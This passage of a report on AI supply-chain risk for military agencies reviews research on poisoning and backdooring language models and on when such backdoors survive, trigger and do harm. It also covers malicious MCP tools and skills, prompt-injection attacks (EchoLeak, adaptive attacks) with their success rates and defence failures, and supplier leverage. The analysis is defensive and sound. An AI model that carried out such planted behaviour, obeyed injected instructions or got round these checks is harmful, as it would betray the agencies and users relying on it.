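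An attacker can also plant hidden behaviour when an intermediary takes a finished model and trains it further. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, a coding-tools company that built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A customer of such a company relies on the original developer, the intermediary and whoever supplied the intermediary's data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) covers a similar range of ways to plant such behaviour, from shared datasets to ready-trained models.

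Finally, someone who holds the weights can train the hidden behaviour into them and distribute the result as an ordinary model. A supplier could do this in an update, a possibility the US government has raised in its legal arguments about supply-chain risk. An attacker with the weights can test the backdoor before release, unlike someone who only posts text on the web and hopes a developer will collect it.

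A model with planted behaviour may look clean when the customer receives it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves only if it has a tool for running commands, so a test in an ordinary chat window would not reveal it. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports harmful behaviour that lies dormant until the customer trains the model on harmless data of its own. In one small model, such training raised the average rate of the planted behaviour from 1.0 to 98.7 per cent. An agency could therefore activate the behaviour by customising the model for its own work.

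### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the model is. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In each poisoned document, a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish.

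The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which was 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

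The team chose gibberish because they could measure it clearly straight after pretraining, without fine-tuning. In further experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic added in its account of the work that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns against concluding that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

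The most direct follow-up suggests this caution was right. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run an attacker's program when triggered. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

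The attack worked well when poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, which was about 500,000 documents, judging by the document counts for the smaller doses. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4 per cent of the test prompts. With 250, no model produced it in any of five runs across the three model sizes. Each low-dose run was a single trial, and results varied a lot between trials even at the full dose, so the true threshold is uncertain. Even so, the gibberish experiment is not good evidence that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent.

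A poisoned model can enter a defence system unnoticed and do harm there only if the attacker gets the behaviour into the model, the behaviour survives later training, its trigger occurs in use, and its effect matters.

### Access to the training data

Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any particular document into a developer's training data, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

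Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an attacker could get text in through public comment sections. They simulated the comments, so as not to harm real websites, and multiplied three probabilities. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages in a large web archive that developers often use. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 per cent of the simulated comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filters for language and quality:

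0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker therefore has about a 0.13 per cent chance of success on a random page. At that rate, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and nearly 400 million to place the 500,000 that Hu and colleagues used. Skipping pages without comment sections would reduce these numbers to roughly 6,500 and 13 million.

Even the smaller totals are probably too low. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Many sites also block automated posting. The filters came from one openly published training recipe, and a commercial developer's private filters might catch more. A small group, let alone a state, could post a few thousand comments, but posting thirteen million would take a large campaign that somebody might well notice.

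None of this limits an attacker who works for the developer or an intermediary, or who publishes an open-weight model that an agency downloads. The obstacles for such an attacker are the company's internal controls and the agency's choice of supplier.

### Survival through later training

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As Zhan and colleagues recount, the team gave models a backdoor that made them write vulnerable code, and it remained active after training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the behaviour became slightly more common, which Hubinger's team thought might be noise or a result of the model's improved abilities. The team had trained the behaviour in directly, so the result applies more to an insider or intermediary than to someone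 who puts poisoned data on the web.

Hu and colleagues closed part of that gap with a backdoor planted only during pretraining, which survived three stages of clean post-training. It was stronger in larger models. When the trigger was an ordinary phrase, the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest.

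In other 2026 experiments, clean training weakened planted behaviour much more. Zhan and colleagues used coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters that uploaded a file of passwords whenever a program contained a certain comment. At first, the behaviour appeared in all 100 test cases. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it appeared in 8, 20 and 7 cases respectively, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work, then barely changed those numbers. But when the researchers simulated a more careful attacker by preparing the models to resist later training, the behaviour still appeared in 22, 76 and 36 cases after both stages.

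A buyer who compared the backdoored versions of the 30-billion-parameter model with the original would have known that something was wrong. The original solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of software problems, the version with the basic backdoor 6.7 per cent, and the version prepared to resist training 5.3 per cent. A more skilful attacker might avoid this damage. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned and clean models scored about the same on ordinary tests.

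Clean training was even more effective in Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. The researchers poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger phrase made models of up to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean comparisons between good and bad answers reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. When the researchers also poisoned some of those comparisons, the backdoor came back. In one small model, the attack succeeded almost every time after they poisoned 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples and no more than 1 per cent of the comparisons. An agency that checks the data for each stage separately could therefore miss small amounts of poisoned data that work together.

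These results conflict less than they seem to. The clean comparisons in that experiment taught models to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of the planted behaviour. Clean training for a command-line agent would not necessarily contradict a false belief about what to do when a certain phrase appears. If this explanation is right, post-training will tend to remove the planted behaviour it addresses and leave much of the rest. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't be sure that post-training will address it.

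It is not settled how a model's size affects whether fine-tuning can remove planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over another, and fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. They planted a general preference with no trigger, so their finding may not apply to backdoors. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and commercial frontier models are far larger than any model in these poisoning experiments.

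### A trigger that occurs in use

An attacker can choose a trigger string that never occurs in normal text, but somebody then has to place it where the agent will read it. This is easy if the agent searches the web. On a classified network, the string would have to arrive in something like a partner's report or a captured document.

Ordinary words avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues used file locations containing the name "anthropic", which might occur naturally on that company's computers. Over 32 attempts, this trigger succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts in their largest model, compared with 10.5 per cent for a rare string hidden in surrounding text. It worked equally well with file locations that were not in the poisoned documents. For the summary agent, a comparable trigger might be the name of a vehicle or a headquarters.

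The success rate for a single attempt is lower, at 50.9 per cent for the ordinary trigger and 1.8 per cent for the rare one. This rate matters less to an attacker who wants to break into a network, because the agent needs to run the command only once and a busy agent will offer many chances. It matters more if the attacker wants one sighting left out of one morning's summary. There may be only one chance to do that, and the backdoor would fail about half the time even with the better trigger.

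Timing also makes the attack difficult, because pretraining takes place months or more before an agency uses a model, when the attacker is unlikely to know which bridge will matter. A broader trigger, such as every mention of the vehicle, would still work later, but it would also go off in exercises and in any test that used realistic reports. A narrow trigger is hard to discover by accident. When Hu and colleagues left the trigger out, their poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of responses, and never on a standard set of command-line tasks. Searching a model for a trigger that nobody has described is much harder than checking how well the model performs.

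### An effect that matters

Most of the effects researchers have planted would do limited damage on an isolated network. A command to download the attacker's program or upload passwords would fail without an internet connection. Staff would notice at once if the morning summary were gibberish.

A quiet omission would do the most harm in the summary agent, but none of these experiments planted one. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and left open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its circumstances just as durably. Leaving out every report that mentions a certain vehicle is a simple rule, so it may be easier to plant than a subtle flaw tailored to each new program. That is a guess, and an attacker working only through web text could not check it in advance.

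There is slightly better evidence for skewed judgement. Before fine-tuning, the largest poisoned model in the experiments by Graf and colleagues favoured the attacker's chosen company about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54 and 51 per cent. A 3-point bias would be hard to detect in a summary, but it would rarely change a commander's decision. DeepSeek-R1 shows that a much larger model can do subtly worse work when a certain topic comes up, although nobody has shown that an attacker could produce such an effect deliberately.

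The danger is more immediate for agents that write code or run commands on connected networks, such as those that Army Cyber Command is building to run and defend the Army's network. For such an agent, the fixed command that Hu and colleagues planted would be enough for an attack, because the attacker could change the program at the download address at any time without altering the model again.

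## Compromised tools, software packages and documents

An agent assembles part of its supply chain while it works, so an attacker may be able to subvert it without changing its weights or code, by influencing what it reads and which tools it uses. In *SoK*, a February 2026 survey of such attacks, Yang, Yang and colleagues point out that an agent often chooses its run-time dependencies by how relevant they appear.

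In one example, an agent that books business travel searches the web for hotels near a conference in Berlin, finds a blog post that promises a corporate discount, and downloads a software library that the post recommends. The agent's owner approved neither the post nor the library. An attacker could publish both and wait for an agent to find them, without having to break into any system.

### Where an attack can enter

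Yang and colleagues divide the run-time supply chain into data and tools. Some attacks through data end when the agent finishes its session, while others persist in a memory or document collection that the agent consults later. Attacks through tools can occur when the agent chooses a tool (discovery), when its software loads the tool's code (implementation) or when the agent uses the tool (invocation). The table applies these categories to the invented summary agent.

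| Route | What the attacker does | Example in the summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data, within one session | Puts hostile text in material the agent reads for the current task | A report contains a sentence telling the agent to ignore sightings near the bridge |
| Data, across sessions | Corrupts a store that the agent searches later | A false entry in the sightings database affects every draft that draws on it |
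| Tools, discovery | Gets the agent to choose the wrong tool | A rogue search tool has a description that fits the staff's requests better than the real tool's |
| Tools, implementation | Corrupts the code behind the right tool | An updated database connector silently drops certain rows |
| Tools, invocation | Gets the agent to misuse a genuine tool | Text in a report leads the agent to search the wrong dates |

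The staff can almost eliminate the discovery problem by connecting the agent to one named search tool. They can't restrict its data in the same way, because the agent's job is to read other people's reports. Most companies try to keep hostile documents out, but an intelligence service deliberately collects its adversary's documents and messages. An adversary who knows that an agent will read them can include text aimed at the agent.

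A small number of corrupted documents can do lasting damage. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, attackers altered 0.1 per cent of a document collection and controlled the answers to 70 per cent of the questions they had targeted. In GenAI.mil's collection of 50,000 searchable policy documents, 0.1 per cent would be 50. An outsider would struggle to get that many into an official library, but might more easily get false reports into a database that takes in partners' material every night.

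One agent's output can also become another's input. If the summary agent copied a hostile sentence into its draft, an agent at a higher headquarters might treat that draft as the work of a trusted colleague. Researchers have shown that text can spread itself between email assistants in this way, even when the assistants' code has no flaws.

### Packages and tools that change after approval

The most familiar route is a tampered software package, like the one SolarWinds's customers installed. Agents that write code often install packages themselves in the middle of a task. Common installation programs let a package run code while it installs, so a malicious package can do damage before the agent uses it. Models also sometimes name packages that do not exist. The invented names are fairly predictable, so an attacker can register one and publish malicious code under it. The summary agent cannot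 install anything, but an agent that does a data engineer's work, of the kind Army Cyber Command wants, might well need to.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. A program called an MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, describes each tool and the inputs it accepts, and carries out the agent's requests.

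A server does not have to state what access its tools need. Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that a server that offers to search files may also run any command, and that the protocol cannot detect or prevent this. Tool descriptions are also a danger because the agent's software passes them to the model as text, so a hostile sentence in a description can affect the model even if the agent never uses the tool.

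Approving a tool once offers limited protection, because whoever runs the server can change the tool later. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, note that many agents never recheck a tool's description after accepting it. They also report that 99 publicly catalogued security flaws in 2025 involved MCP.

The best-known case is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. Its first fifteen releases worked as advertised. In September 2025 its publisher added a line of code that copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and according to Lotfi and Karim the package reached hundreds of organisations before its removal. A buyer who tested any of the first fifteen releases would have found nothing wrong. A valid signature on the sixteenth would have confirmed who published it but would not have revealed the added line.

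As with Orion, an isolated network would have kept the copied emails from leaving, but it would not stop an update to the summary agent's database connector from hiding rows.

### Malicious skills

A skill is an add-on that equips an agent for a particular kind of task. It may contain code, written instructions for the model, or both, so a malicious skill can attack the computer directly or mislead the agent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, has a public marketplace of skills. When attackers targeted the marketplace in early 2026, anyone could publish a skill there without review, and each skill ran with all the access the agent had.

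The attackers' campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc, ran from late January to early February. Its skills installed a program that steals login details from developers' computers. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on the marketplace, or about 12 per cent, and attributed 335 of them to this campaign. By mid-February it had counted 824 malicious skills, but their share had fallen to about 8 per cent because the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

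Those shares come from one marketplace during an attack and are a poor guide to skills in general. Bhardwaj also describes a scan of 98,380 skills from several platforms that confirmed only 157 (0.16 per cent) as malicious. Another study found at least one security weakness in 26.1 per cent of 42,447 skills, but a weakness is usually a mistake, so this figure is not comparable with the share of malicious skills.

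Automatic scanning helps to some extent. Bhardwaj's scanner raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills. Judging by its published scores, it missed 20 of 270 malicious ones. Bhardwaj drew some of the test skills from the ClawHavoc campaign, so the scanner might miss more skills from a new campaign.

Neither Lotfi and Karim nor Bhardwaj identifies a defence or intelligence body among the victims of these two attacks, but that is weak evidence that there were none. The hundreds of organisations that used postmark-mcp are unnamed, a contractor's developer could have installed an OpenClaw skill without telling the customer, and armed forces have good reasons to keep such losses secret.

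### Hostile text in a document

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without a package, tool or skill, by writing an instruction to the agent and putting it where the agent will read it, perhaps in an appendix that a busy person would skip. The model may then follow the instruction as though the staff had written it.

In 2025 researchers demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial product. Their attack, which they called EchoLeak, used a specially written email to make the assistant send out sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. Lotfi and Karim treat EchoLeak as a demonstration, so it is evidence that such an attack was possible but not that anyone lost data.

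Britain's NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model doesn't separate them. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports the NCSC's conclusion that defenders can only hope to make prompt injection less likely or less harmful.

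The same article describes an experiment that suggests a simpler attack, which does not need the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. The security company Tracebit hid short texts in a simulated company network to trigger the safety rules of hackers' AI agents and make them stop. The agents completed at least one attack in 91 per cent of runs without such a text and in 15 per cent with one. Tracebit used the method for defence, but an attacker who planted such a text in a report might stop the summary agent in the same way. The staff might take some time to find which of several hundred reports had caused the refusal.

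### How often prompt injection succeeds

In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early government measurement of how often attackers can hijack AI agents. CAISI staff tested agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then devised attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had not used in the design. The best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in settings they were not designed for.

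The model did not become weaker between the two tests. Its score of 11 per cent measured resistance to attacks that its developer could have known about, so the score is of limited use to an official who expects a capable state to invent new ones.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which uses 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions, across 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Against most of the other models, the attacker succeeded between 24 and 53 per cent of the time. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference, although CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security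 from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not uniformly harder to hijack. That competition drew more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

Scores on a fixed set of attacks go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September system card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model. The most likely reason for the increase is that Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

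Two experiments from late 2026 tested attackers that could learn from failure. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with prompt injections collected from real websites. The original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. An AI system then revised each failed attack, for up to 64 attempts in all. Success rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent against the other five models.

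The other experiment used a stronger attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, gave a team of AI agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon powered the attackers, it was also the most resistant target, withstanding every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in only one. Resistance depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Within the first 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models but only 87 per cent of those by an equally capable attacker.

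These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. They also counted any irrelevant tool request as a successful attack, even a harmless one, so a model that would have refused to do serious damage could still fail the test. But the same conditions applied to every model, so they do not easily explain the large gap between the open-weight models and Gemini 4 Argon. An agency that prefers open-weight models because it can run them on its own may be accepting a much higher risk of hijacking.

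An attacker outside a classified network would not see how the summary agent responded to each attempt, but could test attacks elsewhere on the same model if it is commercially available or open-weight. Testing on a different model may also help, because CAISI found that attacks that succeeded against more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too.

The attacker's goal also affects the chance of success. Chen and colleagues compared attacks meant to change an agent's answer with attacks meant to make it change something, such as a file or a message. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded 41 per cent of the time and the second 8 per cent. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81 and 29 per cent. The summary agent's answer is its draft, so an attacker who wants a sighting left out needs only the first kind, which succeeded more often against both models.

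### How well defences work

Developers have tried three main defences against prompt injection: training the model to ignore hostile instructions, filtering what it reads, and checking what it is about to do. Anthropic combines the last two in some of its products. The Decoder reported that in 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time without this combination and never with it. That is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, even if the scenarios are typical of what attackers will try.

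Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat the two layers independently, because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. Yang and colleagues doubt that one AI system can reliably guard another. If the guard reads the same hostile text as the agent, the text may mislead both. This objection is weaker against a guard that sees only the proposed action, but such a guard also has less information for judging whether the action makes sense.

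Some published defences have failed badly once attackers adapted to them. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on one type of web agent protected by a defence called SnapGuard succeeded 15.9 per cent of the time at first, and 80.6 per cent after the researchers adapted the attacks to it. The defence that performed best against adapted attacks on that type of agent compares each proposed action with the user's task, and it still let 74.1 per cent of the attacks succeed.

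Training agents on more attacks is not a dependable remedy either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack in slightly different words.

Filters also raise false alarms. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model at detecting injections, but it also flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of harmless web pages. At that rate, an agent that read 2,000 harmless documents a day would send roughly 280 to 300 of them to a person for checking. A small model that the researchers trained for the task raised false alarms on only 1.4 to 7.4 per cent of pages, depending on the format. That would still mean between 27 and 148 documents a day, if military reports resembled web pages.

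A model's ability to spot injections is also poor evidence that it will resist them. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model in these tests followed a hostile instruction during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked about it separately.

### The chance of a hijack on any one day

A low success rate can still produce frequent hijacks if an agent reads enough. Suppose that one document in 1,000 hijacks the agent. That would be the case if, for example, one document in 40 contained an injection and 4 per cent of injections worked. If the agent reads 2,000 documents a day, and each has the same chance of hijacking it regardless of the others, the chance of at least one hijack in a day is

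1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86 per cent. For an agent that reads 300 reports a night, it would be about 26 per cent. The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. It could be far too high for a network that carries only vetted reports and too low for an agent that reads captured documents from an enemy who expects it to.

The calculation assumes that hijacks happen independently, but in real attacks they do not. An attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it, and Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes that compromises every agent that summarises it. Hijacks would then come in clusters. If 20 hijacks happened on one day in ten and none on the other nine, the average would still be two a day, as in the calculation, but the chance of a hijack on any given day would be 10 per cent instead of 86.

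Repeated attempts at an attack are not independent. CAISI tried five kinds of attack once each and found an average success rate of 57 per cent, which rose to 80 per cent after 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing for the same reason.

Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks, which matters to an agency that wants a second model to check the first. In the seven-model experiment, the separate success rates imply that attacks would have succeeded against all seven models on about 12 per cent of tasks if the models' weaknesses were unrelated, but the actual figure was 28 per cent. Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, failed on about 314 of the 1,024 tasks, and all six other models failed on 284 of those. The researchers tailored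 the attacks to each model, so the same text did not necessarily fool all seven, but a task on which the most resistant model fails is likely to defeat a model checking its work.

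## Dependence on a supplier and on its government

An agent can fail its users even if nobody has tampered with it and no hostile text has reached it. The company that makes the model may retire the version the staff rely on, or decide that the model should not help with certain military work. Supplier leverage is a supplier's power to withhold, restrict or change a product that the user depends on. It differs from compromise because the product still works as its maker intends, but the maker and the user want different things.

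To detect the leverage that a supplier or its government has over it, an agency has to read the contract, find out who controls the computers that run the model, and estimate how long its staff could manage without the model. It cannot detect this leverage by examining the model.

The US military faced this problem in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a programme to speed up the use of AI for targeting and battlefield intelligence. Google was then the programme's main industrial partner, and thousands of its employees had protested against the company's involvement. Palantir took over the contract (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

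By June 2026, President Trump had told national security agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on. Companies must also be unable to change such a system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. How closely an agency can meet that standard depends largely on how the supplier delivers the model.

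### Three forms of delivery

The supplier of a hosted model runs it on computers that the supplier controls. If the summary agent used a hosted model, its software would send the supplier the staff's instructions, the overnight reports and every search result. The supplier could also replace the model, add a filter that blocks some requests, or close the account. A contract can forbid these actions, but the supplier would still be technically able to take them.

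OpenAI says that, under its agreement with the Department of Defense, its models run only in the cloud, cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop", and the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the protections it runs around the model. "In the loop" could mean anything from maintaining servers to reading individual requests. OpenAI presents the arrangement as a strength because it makes the company's limits on use easier to enforce. That ability to enforce limits also gives OpenAI clear leverage over the department. OpenAI published this description in February, and it is hard to reconcile with the standard that the White House set four months later, unless the parties have since changed the terms.

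A supplier can instead install the weights on a government network that it cannot reach from outside. It then sees nothing unless somebody sends it records, and it cannot switch off the installed copy. It can still offer or withhold updates. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim in the Anthropic litigation that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the court thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

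An agency that downloads a copy of an open-weight model needs no further dealings with the publisher. The copy will work for as long as the agency has computers to run it, and the agency's engineers can retrain it.

| Supplier's power | Hosted service | Weights installed on a government network | Open-weight model run by the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Potentially every request and answer | Only what the agency or a contractor passes on | Nothing |
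| Change | The model and its filters, at any time unless the contract forbids it | Only through updates that the agency accepts | Only future versions |
| Refuse | By blocking requests, through contract terms, or through refusals trained into the model | Through contract terms or trained refusals | Through licence terms or trained refusals, which the agency can try to train away |
| Switch off | Yes | Not the installed copy, unless it needs a licence check; the supplier can end support | No |

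Trained refusals appear in every column, because they are part of the weights. A change of delivery does not remove them.

The table also covers only the model. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven, and licenses it to the US military and its allies, even though public money paid for its development. An agency could hold its own copy of every model in Maven and still depend on Palantir for the software that connects those models to its data.

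### Removing Claude from military systems

Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a supplier. The best public example is the removal of Anthropic's Claude from US military systems in 2026. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted no such restrictions. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that Claude was then the only AI model available in the military's classified systems. A senior official told Axios in mid-February that disentangling it would be enormously painful. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to remove it.

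A source close to Palantir said that installing a different model in place of Claude was simple, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the time needed at minutes. Reworking everything that people had built around Claude was slower. For the summary agent, staff would have to rewrite instructions that they had tailored to the old model, check that the new model requests searches correctly, repeat their tests and obtain a new security approval.

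A Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026) gives examples from March. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers expected to lose the agents they had created to sift large amounts of data. Some staff had gone back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department's AI chief said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month even to begin the change where Claude was supporting operations against Iran.

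It is not clear when the department stopped using Anthropic's products. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models, and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped. But people familiar with the matter said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran, and several said that it was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline). Michael and these sources can both be right only if the remaining use was outside Maven.

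The department says the removal took just over seven months and finished more than five weeks after the deadline. That was much less time than Saunders estimated, perhaps because many of the systems that received new models already had approval.

Seven months is also a poor measure of the technical difficulty. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline, which was a bad time to replace an intelligence tool. Some staff deliberately worked slowly, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. Many of them thought Claude was better. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. This reluctance to switch is also a form of lock-in,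 and a faster approval process would not remove it.

Agents with wide access would probably be harder to replace than Claude was. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in March that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, in tightly controlled parts of its classified systems. Replacing an agent that can write to databases or send messages would mean rebuilding more connections, and the new model could make a damaging mistake through any of them.

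Users also have to adjust to a new model. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers need checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. An analyst who had learned that the old model confused dates might check every date in the new model's draft but not notice that the new model tends to skip long reports.

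Anthropic used its leverage by refusing to change its terms. It evidently did not switch Claude off, since staff kept using it throughout the dispute. The customer ended the relationship, and its order also affected contractors who had no dispute with Anthropic. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore lose access to it because of a decision by the supplier, the customer or a government.

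### The "any lawful use" clause

The department also tried to reduce its suppliers' leverage through contracts. In a January 2026 memo, which the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The agreements for classified networks that the War Department announced on 1 May allow "lawful operational use". Google's agreement reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story in Hiru News.

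Without such a clause, a supplier's own terms may apply by default. The federal government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software on commercial terms, as Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains.

Michael defends the clause on the grounds that no single private company should set the rules of the US military. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander should not discover in the middle of an operation that a supplier objects to it.

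The argument assumes, however, that the law already contains the limits that matter. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. If she is right, the clause removes a check where Congress has provided no other. Contractual limits are a weak substitute for legislation because the parties can renegotiate them in private. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

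Outsiders cannot judge how much the clause has changed, because the department has published very little of the contracts. Warren asked whether the terms were identical for all eight companies and whether OpenAI's had changed since February.

The clause governs what the agency may ask the model to do, but the model may still refuse a task if its developer trained it to. OpenAI says that it is not giving the department models with their "guardrails off". An agency that needs a model for a sensitive task therefore has to test the model on that task before relying on the contract.

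The government also has leverage over its suppliers. Under the June memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the new policy. The head of an agency may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The requirement may make suppliers more compliant, but it also creates a new way for an agency to lose a product suddenly. For example, an office that uses a platform company's agent could lose the model inside it because of the model developer's conduct elsewhere.

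### How much safety several suppliers bring

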